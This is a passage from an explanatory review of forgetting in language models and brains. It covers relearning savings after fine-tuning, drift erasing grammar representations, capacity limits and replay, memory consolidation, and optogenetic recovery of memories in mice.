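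Zhou also compared relearning with first-time learning. For 192 new invented facts, the right answer typically needed 3.7–4.0 updates to reach a 90% share. Facts the model had learned before needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control, a reduction equal to roughly 18% of the updates needed for first-time learning. The fraction of an update comes from interpolating between measurements after two and four updates. The 18% is less certain than the difference in log-odds, because the new facts were a separate group and the confidence interval included zero in one of the three runs.

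A saving of less than one update has little practical value for a single fact, although it might add up for someone refreshing thousands. A small saving also doesn't mean that the model had lost most of what it knew, since an intact fact can be slow to relearn too.

Forgetting in these runs was also only partial. When relearning began, the learned copies were still ahead of the controls by 0.38–0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. When Zhou compared facts with similar starting odds, the advantage was 0.22–0.26 nats, so the head start does not seem to explain the advantage. But that comparison depends on having enough such facts from both the learned copies and the controls. Overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a higher learning rate reduced the starting gap to about 0.09 nats but ruined the model.

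Savings can mislead when a model has forgotten very little. Before the stream of new facts began, savings were −4.89 because the learned copies already gave the right answer so much probability that relearning could barely raise it. Between 50 and 250 updates, savings stayed at 0.18–0.21 while the learned copies' lead shrank and then partly returned, so current accuracy was a poor predictor of how fast a copy would relearn. If new training gradually erases facts, relearning should take longer as that training continues, but 250 updates may be too few to show this.

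All of these results come from one small model and from facts it had learned shortly before. A fact that appears many times in pretraining, such as Milan's location, might leave a stronger trace. Testing this would be much harder, because a researcher would need a copy of the model that had been trained on text about Milan and Italy without ever learning that Milan is in Italy.

### A forgotten first language

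A forgotten language can also leave a trace. Children adopted from abroad usually have no conscious memory of their first language as adults. Yet Korean adoptees raised in Sweden and the Netherlands learned to tell Korean speech sounds apart faster than people who had never heard the language. One common explanation is that the brain is especially adaptable early in life and so keeps what it learns then.

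Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for the same effect in speech-recognition models, which have no developmental stage like childhood. They trained models on recordings in one language and then switched abruptly to another, using French, German and English. The learning rate did not fall after the switch, so smaller updates alone could not explain any lasting effect of the early training.

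In the main example, a model learned German for 8,400 updates and then French. Its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. Its accuracy was 25.4% when the sound was scrambled, so the recording was barely helping it predict the words. After further training, its French was about as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%).

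To calculate the German score, the researchers combined the part of the model that processes sound, which kept changing, with the part that had originally turned its output into German text. A low score could therefore mean that the two parts no longer matched, even if the first still registered German sounds. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from the model's internal states. The classifier did better on this model than on one that had learned only French, most clearly in the first four of the twelve layers that process sound.

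Plantinga and colleagues then trained the models on German. Those that had learned it before reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer updates than models that knew only French. They also needed 12.8% fewer updates than models that had learned English before French, so most of the saving came from having learned German rather than just an extra language. The advantage shrank most when the researchers swapped the earliest layers between models with and without early German.

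People retain something similar. Korean adoptees in Sweden had an advantage with the sounds of Korean but scored below non-adopted Swedes on its grammar. Plantinga and colleagues propose that a system can't easily change its basic representations once later learning depends on them, but can overwrite higher-level ones with little disruption. They did not test grammar in the models, and their results don't rule out a role for biology in people.

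A model can also relearn a language faster without having kept any particular word, because knowing the sounds of German helps with every German word. Similarly, a fine-tuned language model might relearn where cities are faster than an untrained one because it still processes city names well, even if it has kept none of their locations.

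## Slow loss of the stored fact

Relearning can also suggest that a memory is gone, if it takes as long as learning the same thing for the first time. Luo and colleagues found that relearning was this slow for some of what a transformer had learned before very long fine-tuning, and their other measurements also suggested that the memory was gone. Their experiments are the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can damage a model's stored knowledge as well as its access to that knowledge.

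### Rules a model stops using, then stops understanding

Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar so they would know exactly what the model had learned. The grammar starts with one symbol and replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, continuing for four levels to produce a sequence of 16 symbols. The main version had 24 symbols, each of which could be replaced by any of six pairs, like synonyms. After training a transformer with 12.6 million weights on this grammar, they fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. This fine-tuning removed rules and taught no new ones, so there were no new facts to compete with the old rules or take up their space.

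They tracked the deleted rules with two probes. First, they had the model generate thousands of sequences and counted how often it used a deleted pair. The share fell quickly from half to almost zero. Second, they took a sequence made with the remaining rules, swapped one pair for a deleted synonym, and compared the model's internal states for the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the model still treats the pairs as synonyms. They also swapped in a pair with a different meaning to see how low the similarity would fall if the model no longer treated the pairs as synonyms.

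The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped generating deleted pairs. Similarly, a person who no longer says "sofa" may still know that it means "couch". The similarity started to fall toward the level for different meanings only after orders of magnitude more updates. At about the same time, the model became worse at predicting what should follow a deleted pair, so the probe was measuring something the model used.

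A classifier that read symbols from the model's internal states also began to fail on deleted pairs, even when the researchers used whichever layer gave the best result. But they had trained it only on the remaining pairs, so it could have failed because the model now represented the deleted pairs differently, not because the information was gone.

### Evidence for random drift

When the learning rate $\eta$ falls, the time a change takes should grow as $1/\eta$ if it builds up from consistent updates and as $1/\eta^2$ if it builds up from random ones. Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. Rescaling time by $\eta$ lined up the curves for generating deleted pairs, and rescaling it by $\eta^2$ lined up the curves for representing those pairs. They also changed the training in three other ways.

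| Change to the fine-tuning | Generating deleted pairs | Representing deleted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | Stops about 10 times later | Fades about 100 times later |
| No further push on symbols that are already very improbable | Stays at a low level | Fades at the same time as before |
| Weights pulled toward their original values | Stops at the same time as before | Fades later, or not at all |
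| Weights pulled toward zero | Stops at the same time as before | Fades sooner if the pull is strong |

The representations of the deleted rules fade because small random changes to the weights damage them and training doesn't correct the damage. The changes are random because each update depends on a random sample of the data, and they go uncorrected because the new data never uses the deleted rules. The second row shows that continued suppression of the rules during training isn't the cause. Similarly, a model that trains on text that never mentions Milan gets no correction if its link from Milan to Italy starts to weaken.

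But random drift probably doesn't explain most of the damage from invented towns. Kaplan and colleagues also pulled the weights toward an earlier copy, and the pull protected old facts only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning the new ones. Drift might contribute to the slow loss that Palit and colleagues observed, and repeating their experiment at several learning rates would help show how much.

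### When the relearning advantage disappears

Luo and colleagues also took copies of the model from different stages of fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar. Some copies came from the period after the model had stopped using the deleted rules but before its representations of those rules faded. These copies relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. This advantage shrank with further fine-tuning. The last copy relearned the top-level rules faster than a new network, but the rules at the other three levels more slowly.

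This result comes from a single run, and slow relearning can have a cause other than lost storage. Relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and retraining had to reverse that. Slow relearning is good evidence of lost storage only together with the failing probes and predictions.

One result resembles spontaneous recovery but came from near-random output. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence and let it write the second, it used deleted top-level rules more often late in fine-tuning. By then it had stopped recognising first halves that contained deleted pairs, so it continued them almost at random. Most of these continuations broke the grammar, but a few happened to match a deleted rule. The return of an old answer is evidence of surviving storage only if it occurs more often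 than chance predicts.

Luo and colleagues then repeated the study with real languages. They trained a model with 34 million weights on documents that switched between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 updates, but its internal states began to lose the difference between a coherent French sentence and the same sentence with its words scrambled only after about 100. Copies saved before that point regained French almost immediately when retrained on both languages. Copies saved at 1,000 updates or later needed almost as much training as a model that had learned only English. English and Turkish gave similar results, but two larger models for writing computer code showed this gap between the loss of output and the loss of internal distinctions only in some cases.

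These experiments tracked rules and whole languages, not individual facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' control experiment, a model trained only on facts it already knew still recalled other known facts, so ordinary fine-tuning may end before drift harms them much. That model was also trained on the same kinds of question, which could have protected whatever the trained and tested facts had in common.

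### When a model runs out of room

A network could also lose stored facts because it has no space for new ones. *Decay happens* describes catastrophic interference as a result of the network's finite number of connections. Once the network is saturated, each new pattern disrupts old ones.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the effect of limited capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2–4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights could hold at most about 3 megabytes. They trained one model of this size on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens in total). Then they fine-tuned both on Spanish and measured how much worse their English became.

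To protect the English, they had a frozen copy of each model generate text, and penalised the model in training for changing its predictions on that text:

$$L = L_{\text{Spanish}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}})$$

Here $L_{\text{Spanish}}$ is the ordinary loss on Spanish, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This form of replay needs none of the original training data.

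The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. In a larger set of runs, every model reached a target level of Spanish when the penalty was weak, but forgot a lot of English. When the penalty was strong, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Among models that were equally good at English beforehand, larger ones forgot less.

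A full model that takes in a million bits has to give up a million bits of something else. Unlike most evidence for lost storage, this argument doesn't depend on a failure to retrieve something. But Marek and colleagues judged how full their models were by size and length of training, rather than measuring how many bits they held. A heavily trained model might also be hard to retrain for other reasons. However, small models trained on both languages together until they stopped improving could not do well in both either, which suggests a real limit on capacity.

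Replay also worked in a much larger model. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They first prompted the original model with only the start-of-text marker, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. During fine-tuning, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on these passages, which almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

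### Why capacity does not explain the invented towns

A rough calculation suggests that neither the million facts about random codes, which did little damage, nor the million about invented towns, which did a lot, came close to filling the model, so the difference in damage may not conflict with these results. At 2–4 bits per weight, Qwen 2.5-1.5B could hold 3–6 billion bits. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits, so a million places need at least 7.6 million bits, or 0.1–0.3% of that capacity.

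If the model had been full, the codes would also have done about as much damage as the towns. Self-distillation, which uses the same kind of penalty as Marek and colleagues did, also suggests that the model was not full. It let the model learn nearly all the unknown facts in the main experiment with little forgetting, which a full model could not have done.

Capacity therefore sets a minimum amount of forgetting, but a model can forget far more if new facts overlap with old ones. The minimum matters most for small models with very long pretraining. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run.

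### Memories that have not had time to settle

Müller and Pilzecker, who named retroactive interference, thought it damaged storage. According to *Interference and Forgetting*, they proposed that brain activity continues after learning and gradually strengthens the memory, a process called consolidation. A demanding task soon after learning can disrupt consolidation. This would explain why describing landscape paintings made people forget nonsense syllables, even though the two have little in common.

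Wixted (2004), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Forgetting*, argues that most everyday forgetting happens this way, and that learning new answers to old cues mainly explains forgetting in the laboratory. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach found that people remembered more nonsense syllables after sleeping than after the same time awake. In 1967 Bruce Ekstrand had people learn an A–B list and then an A–C list before sleeping or staying awake for eight hours. Sleep improved recall of both lists, even though remembering each list better should have made it interfere more with the other. Alcohol and some sedatives, taken just after people learn a list, also improve their memory for it, which Wixted attributes to reduced interference from new memories.

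Lost access could explain part of the benefit of sleep, because people who sleep form fewer memories that might compete at the test. But people form few memories in an ordinary day that would compete with nonsense syllables. Wixted also cites reports going back more than a century that brain damage impairs recent memories more than old ones, as expected if memories become sturdier with time.

Animal experiments support the idea of a vulnerable period. An, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Contamination of Engram Coactivity Networks During Forgetting*, found that exploring a new place made mice forget where an object had been, but only while that memory was still consolidating. *Proactive and retroactive interference with associative memory consolidation in the snail Lymnaea* describes snails that learned one food-related association and, two hours later, another, which seemed to replace it. If the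 second memory were only suppressing the first, blocking the second should have restored the first. It did not, although another procedure might have.

Some researchers have tried to disrupt older human memories by reactivating them before new learning. *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis* points out that in a widely used word-list version of this experiment, people mainly added second-list words to the first list and did not forget the first-list words.

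Consolidation is a poor match for the damage that fine-tuning does to a model's old facts. Under consolidation, the oldest memories should be the safest, but fine-tuning can change the weights behind facts that a model learned long ago and recalled reliably.

### Bringing a memory back with light

Neuroscientists can tag the cells that are active during an experience so that light can later make them fire. Autore, O'Leary and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Expression of Engrams by Retroactive Interference*, used this method to test whether interference erases a memory in mice. Mice normally spend longer exploring an object that is in the wrong place. Some mice explored one pair of objects in one place and, an hour later, another pair somewhere else, while others skipped the second session. The next day, only the mice that had skipped it spent longer exploring the misplaced object.

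The researchers had tagged hippocampal cells that were active when the mice were in the original place. Activating these cells with light for five minutes before the test, with the original objects present, restored the memory. The same procedure without light did not. Five minutes with the original objects in the original place also restored the memory, although that was too short to create one by itself. In a second experiment, mice learned to fear a place and then spent two hours in a stimulating cage. This weakened their fear when they returned to the place, but light made them freeze as much as mice that had not been in the cage.

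Autore and colleagues also silenced the tagged cells during the second session, and the mice did not forget. Melton and Irwin's explanation of unlearning similarly requires the old memory to become active while a person learns something new. But the mice's memory could be recovered, so this activity can make a memory inaccessible without erasing it.

The method itself supplies some information, because the experimenter uses the tag's record of which cells were active to choose the cells to stimulate. Success shows that these cells can still produce the behaviour, but not that an ordinary cue could activate them or that every detail of the memory has survived.

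Stimulating the tagged cells with light does not always bring back a memory. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave mice foot shocks and then a drug that blocks protein production, which lasting memories require. The mice showed less fear when they returned to the place where they were shocked, but light still made them freeze, as in similar experiments from 2015 and 2017. When a second drug made the block more complete, light no longer had a reliable effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that one drug stops the connections between the tagged cells from growing, and that both together also stop them from forming. They did not test this, and the group that got both drugs had only seven mice.

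### Why recovery can't show that nothing is lost

The belief that people keep every memory owes much to the brain surgeon Wilder Penfield, who electrically stimulated the brains of patients with epilepsy. According to the science magazine Catalyst (2013), some patients reported vivid fragments of memory, and Penfield wrongly concluded that the brain stores all experience. In 1980, Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus argued that the cases of recovered memories people cited did not show that all memories are permanent.

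If someone forgets 100 words and a cue brings back 60, those 60 were still stored. The other 40 could be lost or still stored but not recalled, and the result would be the same. Loftus (2017), in *Eavesdropping on Memory*, describes how a suggestion can become part of someone's memory of an event, so even a vivid report may not be a recovered memory, and researchers have to check it against what happened.

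If researchers had used only the weaker drug treatment in mice, their successes might have misled them into concluding that blocking protein production never affects storage.

Researchers can't solve this problem for a brain, because they can't compare it with the same brain without the memory. They can compare copies of a model that did and did not learn a fact, as Zhou did. If the copies' internal states, predictions and speed of relearning become indistinguishable, the copy that learned the fact has probably lost it. Luo and colleagues came close to this test when they compared the model that had forgotten French with one that had never learned it.

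Researchers can also restore some of a model's original weights to find where the damage is, as Palit and colleagues did. But this method has the same weakness as the tags in mice. The original weights may contain the fact, so restoring them could return it to a model that had lost it completely.
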